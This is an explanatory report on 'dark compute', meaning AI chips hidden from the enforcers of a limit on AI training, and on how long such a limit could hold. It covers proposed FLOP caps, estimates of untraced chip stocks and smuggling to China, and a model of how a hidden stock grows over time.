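# Dark compute: undeclared AI chips and how long a limit on AI training can last

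## What dark compute is and why a training limit depends on it

Dark compute is AI computing hardware that its owner has not declared to whoever enforces a limit on AI training. The term is used in debates about international agreements to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI systems. Most of the proposed agreements work by counting and monitoring the specialized chips used to build those systems, so keeping a stock of uncounted chips is the most obvious way to cheat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses "dark compute" for undeclared facilities that a state might run to get around such an agreement.

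### Chips, operations and training runs

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. The arithmetic consists of enormous numbers of simple floating-point operations. FLOP is the unit for the total number of operations in a job, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the hardware's speed. Many papers write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with FLOP. A limit can apply to either the total or the speed.

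AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Memory also matters for training, but Scher and colleagues judge it less important than speed.

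A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of data and then post-train it, for instance to follow instructions or to write code. Running the finished model is called inference. The size of a training run follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

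Scher and colleagues calculate how much training 16 H100s could do, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles each chip's speed, and operation at 50% of the theoretical maximum, which halves it again. Each chip then performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. On these assumptions, which they call realistic but optimistic, the 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

### Why the proposals go after hardware

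A training limit restricts computation because a developer can estimate the amount beforehand and an inspector can check it. A government worried about dangerous AI would presumably rather ban dangerous capabilities directly, and Scher and colleagues say they would prefer that too, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Computation has also been a decent proxy for capability. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes growing computing power as a key enabler of the current wave of AI, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

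Chips are also much easier to control than code. The physicist Anthony Aguirre points out in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that anyone can copy software, alter it or send it across a border at almost no cost, but can't do the same with hardware. Very few firms can make the hardware. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count one maker of the most advanced lithography machines (ASML), three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and one company, TSMC, that fabricates almost all advanced logic chips.

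Aguirre concedes that a cap on compute is a blunt tool, since compute is a proxy for capability and capability is itself a proxy for risk. The relationship between compute and capability also changes, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

### What counts as dark

Dark compute consists of accelerators that fall under a limit's declaration rule but that nobody has declared. These chips count wherever they are, even in a crate of H100s in an unpowered warehouse, so "secret data center" is too loose a definition for someone designing a limit. They also count regardless of intent, whether a firm forgot to register a cluster or a ministry hid one. The total quantity of dark compute is called the undeclared stock.

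The awkward cases are easier to explain with an invented state that hides 300,000 H100-equivalents before the limit begins, gains another 60,000 a year, and loses 10% of its stock a year.

The state broke no rule when it bought the 300,000 chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would give each party 120 days from its entry into force to find its chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register. So the hidden chips count as dark compute only after day 120. Claiming that some have burned out would not change this, because the draft treats a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction.

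The 60,000 chips a year come from diversion, which means moving a chip from its recorded buyer or route to an unrecorded one. The manufacturer may have logged every one of these chips correctly, so in a sense they were declared. But the draft treaty also requires an updated register at least every 90 days and two weeks' notice of any planned transfer. Under a rule like that, a declaration has to state where the chip is now, so a chip becomes dark compute when it leaves its recorded route.

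Chips in a cluster below the declaration threshold (16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty) are not dark, because the owner has nothing to declare. The invented state might therefore try to split its hoard into 20,000 groups of 15. Scher and colleagues try to block this by counting chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast links between them or work together on a job, and by forbidding parties to break up clusters to escape the rule. Under these rules all 20,000 groups are dark, but an inspector who found one of them might have trouble proving it.

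The threshold varies between proposals. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require a license for data centers above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 100 H100s. A secret cluster of 50 H100s would therefore count as dark compute under the draft treaty but be legal under ControlAI's rule.

The literature is split on whether to include older and consumer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and leave gaming cards and ordinary processors to later research. Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and would count any that an owner could configure for training, once the cluster is big enough. A warehouse full of undeclared gaming cards is therefore dark compute only under the broader rule. A designer who leaves such chips out of the declaration rule should still count them when estimating how long the limit will last, because they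 could weaken it.

The remaining case is computing power rented abroad. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, argue that regulators can control cloud rental more flexibly and precisely than exports of physical chips. If the provider has declared its chips, a customer's forbidden training run misuses declared hardware and involves no dark compute. If a provider in a member country has hidden the chips, they are dark, whoever rents them. The declaration rule does not cover chips in countries that never joined the agreement, so strictly those chips are not dark, but a customer can use them for the same training run. Scher and colleagues would deal with this by denying AI chips to non-members.

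### Hidden chips and misused chips

Misuse of declared chips is a separate problem with separate remedies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use can take place inside a known data center, when some of its activity is missing from the accounts, or on hardware nobody knows about, either in a hidden data center or in a large scattered collection of chips. Only the unknown hardware is dark compute. An inspector can meter the power, tap the network cables or rerun a sample of the declared work in a known data center, but can't use these methods at a site the inspector cannot find.

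Koopmanschap and Barten build their whole analysis on this kind of separation. They start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must sit inside a control regime, meaning the set of declared and monitored facilities. Three sub-problems follow:

- *Preventing escape from the control regime*: no monitored facility violates the agreement.
- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition*: every newly made chip within the rule ends up in a monitored facility.
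- *Detecting hidden capacity*: enforcers find the chips that already exist outside the regime and bring them in.

Dark compute exists when an enforcer fails to control the acquisition of new chips or to detect existing ones. The invented state gains 60,000 chips a year because the enforcer doesn't fully control acquisition, and it keeps its original 300,000 because the enforcer hasn't detected them. The two problems are linked, because an enforcer who controlled every new chip would need to search only once, at the start.

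Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail before monitoring or chip tracking. If monitoring breaks down at a declared facility, its operator can cut the power. If chip tracking breaks down, governments can halt production, because so few plants make the chips. Detection has no equivalent last resort, and it gets harder as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, since small sites look like ordinary buildings. This judgment is about technical feasibility, and it is fairly optimistic about controlling the acquisition of chips. They set aside law and sovereignty, and they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. If a government protected its own smugglers, the flow of chips would be much harder to stop than the small number of factories suggests.

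Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, not their share of the world total. That seems right, because a training run needs the same 30,000 chips however many more are in monitored data centers. Chips hidden at the start are therefore still worth looking for, even though chip output grows quickly and new chips may come to far outnumber them.

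Aguirre is less worried, and argues in Keep the Future Human that the supply chain is concentrated enough for a handful of large companies to verify a cap. He reasons in part that the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version of remote control. Scher and colleagues doubt that remote methods can work while the chips' locations are unknown, because an owner could, for example, decline to update the firmware. Their objection looks decisive for chips that somebody is deliberately hiding.

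Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. If so, mistrust could also wreck an agreement, even if neither side had any dark compute.

### The proposed caps

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name a figure for the largest permitted training run. Three of those four have already been mentioned, and the fourth is *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Its figures below are taken from Koopmanschap and Barten. The last column is calculated from the rate of 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip.

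| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Lighter duty above (FLOP) | H100-equivalents that reach the ban in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴; 10²³ for post-training older models | 10²²: approval and monitoring | about 32 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ (see below) | none given | about 320 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵: license | about 32,000 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵: reporting | about 32,000 |

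Two entries differ from the text of the proposals they describe. Koopmanschap and Barten record 10²⁵ as a strict ban in the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but that proposal gives the figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would "trigger higher scrutiny" of developers who cross it. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading may well be the intended one. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's 10²⁵ line as licensing, but in Keep the Future Human it is a duty to report, and licenses depend on a system's capabilities. Aguirre's 10²⁷ cap covers all the computation that goes into any model output, not just training.

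All four caps are proposals, and as of December 2026 no government bans training runs above a set size. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere came with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act sets FLOP thresholds, but developers who cross one face extra obligations, not a ban. In the United States, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes a "voluntary framework" for developers of highly capable models, which the Trump administration reportedly finalized in August 2026 and declined to publish. In June, the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, but this restricted finished models and did not limit training.

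The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest, which changes how many chips a cheater has to hide. At the rate used in the table, the invented state's 300,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and 10²⁷ in about 39 days, so none of these caps would physically stop it. The choice of cap matters more for a smaller cheater. Thirty-two chips running for a year would break the lowest ban, and no search is likely to find them. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models trained below it to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves a buffer as algorithms improve, so a slight breach need not be a disaster. To break a 10²⁷ ban in a year, a cheater would have to hide tens of thousands of chips, which a search is much more likely to find, but that ban leaves much less room between the largest legal model and a dangerous one.

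## Estimating how much compute is undeclared at the start

Nobody can count chips that an owner is hiding, but an enforcer can estimate how many there might be by subtraction. Few companies make AI chips, so outsiders have a fair idea of how many exist, and most of the big buyers are famous. The procedure starts from everything the makers have produced and takes away whatever has an explanation:

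unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips retired − chips traced to an owner and a site

Koopmanschap and Barten base most of their estimate on data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Chipmakers had produced 20.2 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and the data link 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners held 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners held the other 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

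A treaty with inspections requires tracing chips to buildings, which is much harder than tracing them to companies. The catalog of large data centers that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. That leaves about 17 million chips without a known address, compared with 4.5 million without a known owner.

### What the 20.2 million counts

Koopmanschap and Barten refer to "chips", but their figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers", companies with very large data centers, owned 14.3 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute (71%) at the end of 2025. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for the AI developer xAI (0.55 million) and the cloud company CoreWeave (0.85 million) gives 15.7 million, the number of "chips" that Koopmanschap and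 Barten count as traced.

The mix-up barely affects the world total, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also puts the number of physical chips shipped by then at roughly 20 million. Older chips that count for less than one H100 offset newer ones that count for more. In one row of Epoch AI's data, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips come to 46,554 H100-equivalents, or about a third each. Google's TPUv7 counts for about 2.3. The unit matters a great deal for a particular hoard, because 100,000 A100s amount to about 32,000 H100-equivalents and 100,000 TPUv7s to about 230,000.

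The production figure is itself an estimate. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by model, so Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold from revenue and prices. Its *AI Chip Sales* database, the source of the total, covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. It leaves out smaller designers and the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and installed for its own use.

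The calculation also doesn't subtract retired chips, so it counts scrapped chips as missing and makes the remainder too large. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small, because production has grown so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of the stock. Under a treaty, a deduction for retired chips would be easy to abuse, since a state could report working chips as scrap and outsiders would have little to check the claim against. Even for CoreWeave, a listed company that publishes a lot about its hardware, Epoch AI had to assume that about half of its 17,000 oldest processors were retired in 2023. The draft treaty's requirement for certified destruction therefore looks sensible.

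### Why untraced chips are mostly not hidden

Most of the 3.36 million chips in the "other" category probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of smaller cloud companies may hold the majority. Some belong to national AI projects in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore, and Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Researchers haven't traced these chips because nobody has published a full breakdown. An enforcer with the power to demand sales records could presumably identify most of the owners.

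Catalogs of sites miss even more, including chips whose owner is well known. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. It excludes systems with less than 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time, and covers an estimated 10–20% of the world's total. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, puts its coverage at 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and zero for Apple. Researchers had located less than 4% of Google's TPUs, even though Google was known to own every TPU in existence at that point.

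Coverage has improved a lot since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group's newer catalog covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, compared with the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten report. By late November the catalog had 99 sites, and the five largest held about 4.9 million H100-equivalents. Coverage grew because researchers looked at more places and companies built more very large sites, not because anyone exposed secret facilities.

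We can therefore infer little from the improvement about sites that a government is deliberately hiding. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through sources such as company announcements, news reports and social media posts. A competent covert project would keep out of all of these, so its buildings would be among the last to enter the catalog, however complete the catalog became for other sites.

Many chips also have no working site because they have not been installed yet. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. That would leave 4 to 8 million in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished halls, a range that runs from slightly below the 4.5 million remainder to well above it. An enforcer who counted chips on a single day would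 find millions with an owner but no operating address, and a cheat could claim that its missing chips were among them.

Traced chips can still be hidden. Epoch AI traces most of Nvidia's chips through financial data. Nvidia has said repeatedly that its few largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and the researchers divide that half between companies using analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. They attribute about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, for instance, and about 13% to Meta in 2025. They then add 3–6% to each company's chip count, because large buyers pay less per chip. This is a reasonable way to find out who owns how many chips, but it doesn't use serial numbers or addresses.

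A government could therefore hide chips that belong to one of its own companies without changing the remainder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100-equivalents, and the invented state's 300,000 would be 6% of that. Koopmanschap and Barten's ceiling of about a million holds only if every named company declares all its chips. It is therefore more useful for limiting estimates of what smugglers and small firms hide than of what a state could hide with a hyperscaler's help.

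### How small errors swamp the answer

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one can exceed it. A 2% error in a production count of 20.2 million is about 400,000 chips, more than the invented state is hiding. The real uncertainty is larger, since most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales data span about a factor of two. Some of these errors cancel when the researchers add up many chips and quarters, but their range for Google's TPUs alone is still 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread more than four times the size of the invented state's hidden stock.

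In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a bookkeeping error of this kind. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That is about as many unexplained chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think there are in the world.

Errors in the production count would matter more under a treaty than they do in these data. Epoch AI calculates most Nvidia holdings as shares of Nvidia's sales, so a sales figure that is 2% too high makes the holdings about 2% too high, and the remainder is off by roughly 2% of itself, or 90,000 chips. Treaty inspectors would instead count declared chips in their racks. That count wouldn't change with the production estimate, so the whole 400,000-chip error would end up in the remainder. If the production figure were too high, inspectors would search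 for chips that don't exist, and if it were too low, they could entirely miss a real hoard of 300,000.

To detect the hypothetical state's undeclared chips, the enforcer would therefore have to know total production with an error well below 1.5%. Revenue figures and analysts' estimates are far less accurate than that. Chipmakers' production and shipping records might be accurate enough, and a treaty could require the companies to hand them over.

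### The smuggled chips in China

The best-measured case of AI chips going missing from the records is smuggling to China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

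Smuggled chips leave a legitimate supply chain and reach buyers in China, so the researchers estimated the flow at both ends. For the export end, they collected public allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that total. The Megaspeed figure represents chips that are unaccounted for, since the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. This gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

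The estimate depends almost entirely on the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Before any discount for false allegations, 282,000 H100-equivalents of alleged smuggling would imply a true total of about 350,000 if the detection rate is 80%, and 2.8 million if it is 10%. The 25% figure is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter of cases, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. Epoch AI expects detection to be easier than in some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes their earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

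At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 distributors offering banned chips in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers during the months of 2025 when the US government had banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It then scales the result up because it thinks only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers a reporter could find. This method gives a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

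The headline figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the one from the export end. Their agreement is encouraging, but less so than it looks, because five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence and both rely on some of the same journalism. Averaging the two sets of simulated results also narrows the range, as the researchers point out, which would be fully justified only if the two methods' errors were unrelated. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

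Other published estimates look very different from Epoch AI's, mostly because they cover different years and use different units. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds up the chips that China has bought legally, bought illegally or can use remotely. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS smuggling estimate to 2025. The table compares these estimates with Epoch AI's, with 90% ranges in brackets.

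| Estimate | Years | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
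| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Most of the gap between 140,000 and 660,000 comes from the extra year and the change of unit. For 2024 alone, and in physical chips, CNAS and Epoch AI differ by only about a quarter. The rest of the gap comes mainly from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or the similar H200s, while CNAS assumes about 67%. Epoch AI also assumes that roughly half of the 2025 chips came from Nvidia's much faster Blackwell generation. The three estimates aren't independent, since Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modeled the Chinese market much as CNAS did.

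In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. This fits two entries in the table, 466,000 physical chips and 452,000 H100-equivalents. The 466,000 figure is the more likely match because Tavenner refers to chips. If so, the CSET figure and the median of 660,000 are the same estimate in different units.

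The CSET interview also describes the known schemes as a minimum for the total. Epoch AI is more careful and says the alleged total is neither a maximum nor a minimum, because prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations and some of the chips may have gone elsewhere. Epoch AI still considers a true figure above 300,000 almost certain, although its model gives about a 5% chance that the figure is not that high.

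### What carries over to a treaty

The Chinese government may still be able to trace chips that the US government has lost track of. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so buyers have little reason to hide them from their own government. One broker's $120 million order was for a maker of electrical appliances. If China joined a training limit, its officials could probably find a good part of the 660,000 H100-equivalents by asking. How many became dark compute would depend on whether China chose to declare them.

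The smuggling estimates show that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents can disappear from the records of the manufacturer and the exporting country within two years. The invented state's starting hoard of 300,000 is near the bottom of the range, so it is not an extravagant assumption. The estimates also show that investigators often learn of a shipment long after it has arrived. This delay seriously weakens export enforcement, which tries to stop chips in transit. It matters less for estimating a starting stock, because an enforcer who learns in 2027 about a shipment from 2025 can still add it to the total.

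The detection rate is probably lower for a state program than for commercial smuggling. Smugglers in China advertise because they need customers, and reporters have been able to telephone them. A ministry building a reserve for a covert project would buy quietly and use few intermediaries. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of chip smuggling goes undetected. For a state program, 90% seems the safer assumption.

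Estimates of smuggling also leave out the chips that a country makes for itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China bought 400,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia compute through official channels, out of a total of 1.12 million that excludes smuggled chips. Most of the other 700,000 or so must come from Huawei. Outsiders know Huawei's output only from analysts and press reports, and Epoch's researchers assume that Huawei sold everything it made, which they admit may be wrong. American officials estimating how much compute China could hide would have to worry about Huawei's production records at least as much as about smugglers.

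Customs data offer a partial check on a country's total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an October 2026 analysis of import records and domestic production places about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China. Adding the median estimate for smuggling to the 1.12 million gives about 9% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The two figures are close, but one is based on where the chips are and the other on who owns them, and they may not cover the same months. The gap of one percentage point between them is still 200,000 H100-equivalents.

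### The effect of a later start

The amount of compute a state could be hiding grows with the industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

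When additions to the stock of compute grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at about the same rate. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will add about 29 million during 2026 and bring the stock to about 50 million by year-end. Recent data fit this projection reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that shipments of Google's TPUs alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

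The next table shows the result if a constant share of all chips goes untraced. A share of 1.5% matches the invented state's 300,000 chips at the end of 2025, 3% is roughly the median estimate for smuggling to China, and 5% is roughly Koopmanschap and Barten's unexplained million chips.

| Limit starts at the end of | World stock (H100e) | 1.5% untraced | 3% untraced | 5% untraced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
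| 2025 | 20 million | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.0 million |
| 2026 | 50 million | 760,000 | 1.5 million | 2.5 million |
| 2027 | 126 million | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 6.3 million |

After a year's delay, a state that is just as good at hiding chips as before therefore has two and a half times as many hidden chips. Each month of delay adds about 8%. The 2027 row assumes that growth doesn't slow, so it is meant more to warn of what could happen than to predict what will.

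It is hard to say whether the share would stay constant. The smuggling data offer a little support for this. The estimated flow into China tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total shipments almost tripled. But the data cover only two years, both figures have wide ranges, and changes in the export rules explain part of the increase. Ownership has also become more concentrated, which should make chips easier to trace. By Epoch AI's count, the hyperscalers' share of world compute rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. However, a long public negotiation would warn everyone that a declaration was coming and give a state that wanted a reserve time to build one.

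An enforcer can reduce this problem by starting the records before the limit. If chipmakers began logging every chip and its destination at the end of 2026, and the limit followed a year later, the enforcer would have patchy records for about 50 million H100-equivalents instead of 126 million. The draft treaty also gives its parties 120 days to declare their chips. At current growth the world stock rises by about 35% in that time, so factory monitoring would have to begin on the first day rather than the last.

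## Projecting how the undeclared stock grows, and slowing it

The undeclared stock changes after a limit begins, because its owner keeps acquiring chips while older ones break. The simplest model assumes a constant inflow and losses that are a fixed fraction of the stock:

yearly change in S = F − d × S

Here S is the undeclared stock in H100-equivalents, F is the number added each year and d is the fraction lost each year. If the stock starts at S₀, then after t years it is

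S(t) = F/d + (S₀ − F/d)e^(−dt)

F/d is the stock size at which yearly losses equal yearly inflow. A smaller stock grows toward that size, and a larger one shrinks toward it.

For the invented state, F is 60,000 and d is 0.1, so F/d is 600,000. In the first year the state gains 60,000 H100-equivalents and loses about 30,000 of its original 300,000. Annual losses rise with the stock, so growth slows. The stock reaches about 418,000 after five years and 490,000 after ten, and approaches 600,000 but never reaches it.

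By year five, only about 182,000 of the original chips still work. The other 236,000 working chips arrived after the limit began. An enforcer who estimated the stock perfectly on the first day and then stopped looking for new chips would miss more than half of it by then.

Assuming a constant F is optimistic, because chips get faster. If the state diverts the same number of physical chips every year, but better designs raise the total speed of each year's batch by 20%, the stock reaches about 580,000 H100-equivalents after five years. It has no ceiling as long as chips keep improving.

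### Testing the 10% loss rate

A loss rate of 10% a year gives chips an average life of ten years, which is longer than their owners usually plan for. The big cloud companies have generally spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. If chips lasted only that long on average, d would be 17–20%.

But a chip's accounting life mostly reflects when a newer chip becomes the better buy. A covert project can't simply order newer chips, so it would keep its old ones running. Obsolescence doesn't reduce the stock in H100-equivalents either, since an H100 will perform as many operations per second in 2032 as it did in 2024.

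Physical failure is the better guide to how fast an undeclared stock shrinks. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or chip memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days, according to its 2024 account. If each of these had destroyed a chip, the loss rate would have been 8 or 9% a year. The permanent losses were probably lower, because operators can fix many such faults by restarting or repairing the machine. A covert project might lose chips faster than Meta did, because Meta's chips were fairly new and it had a supply of spare parts that such a project might lack.

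So 10% looks reasonable for chips in heavy use and too high for chips in storage. The next table shows how the invented state's stock would change at other rates.

| Loss rate per year | Average life | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 499,000 | 654,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 10 years | 418,000 | 490,000 | 600,000 |
| 20% | 5 years | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
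| 30% | 3.3 years | 222,000 | 205,000 | 200,000 |

When the failure rate d is 20%, the inflow only replaces the chips that break. Lowering d to 5% makes the long-run stock four times as large, but the five-year stock only about 1.7 times as large, so a designer planning a short limit can tolerate some uncertainty about d.

A less obvious weakness of the equation is that it assumes a new chip is as likely to fail as an old one. Chips bought together may well wear out together. In the extreme case, where every chip lasts exactly ten years and the original stock is brand new, the total climbs to 600,000 after five years and 900,000 just before year ten, and then the original 300,000 all fail. If a state stocks up on new chips shortly before a limit, the equation will probably underestimate its stock for most of the first decade.

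### Where new chips come from

Chips can enter the undeclared stock in four main ways: someone diverts them at sale or in transit, an intermediary buys them for a concealed owner, a factory reports less than it makes, or a secret factory makes them.

Most of the evidence concerns the first two, which overlap. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that two features of the trade make smuggling easier. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad but have them made in other countries, where American police have trouble seeing or stopping a diversion. The designers also often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and it can be diverted at any of these sales.

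Chip smugglers can use simple methods. According to CNAS (2025), most of the Chinese sellers whom journalists interviewed worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and relied on tricks such as labeling a shipment as tea or toys. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen dated large-scale H100 smuggling to early 2024 and cited reporting on eight networks, each with evidence of deals worth over $100 million. CNAS describes one $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip. At that price $100 million buys 2,000 chips, so the invented state would need thirty such deals a year.

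Undercounting at the factory is a different problem because the chips never enter the records. Many of the chips on a silicon wafer are defective, and the share that works is called the yield. Suppose a state's own plants make a million H100-equivalents a year at a true yield of 50%. If the managers report 47% and log the difference as scrap, 60,000 H100-equivalents a year go unrecorded. An outsider who sees only the totals would struggle to tell that the reported yield was three points too low.

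Secret fabrication is the hardest of the four channels for a cheat to use. It takes a factory with lithography machines, chemicals, trained staff and a source of advanced memory, and most of these come from a few suppliers who would notice a new customer. It could also grow the most, since a working plant can keep producing for years.

### The three pathways that C4ADS documented

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched public records for restricted Nvidia chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes three ways such chips probably reach users in China.

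The first route runs through universities and research institutes. According to Chinese government records, these institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of multimillion-dollar contracts, through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry.

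The second route runs through Southeast Asia and India. Trade data from 2023 to 2025 include 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and mainland China.

The third is opaque corporate ownership, as with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Tens of thousands of its Nvidia chips are unaccounted for, and Kondi found a web of owners who may have ties to China.

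These figures help show how chips move, but they are almost useless for estimating F. The university purchases averaged about $30,000 a chip. At that price the 50 shipments held perhaps 450 chips, so the first two pathways together account for about 500. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 physical chips, roughly a thousand times as many. The $4.6 billion figure overcounts smuggling, because it covers everything Megaspeed imported, including the chips that Nvidia later found where they belonged. Kondi argues that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips that the documents name explicitly.

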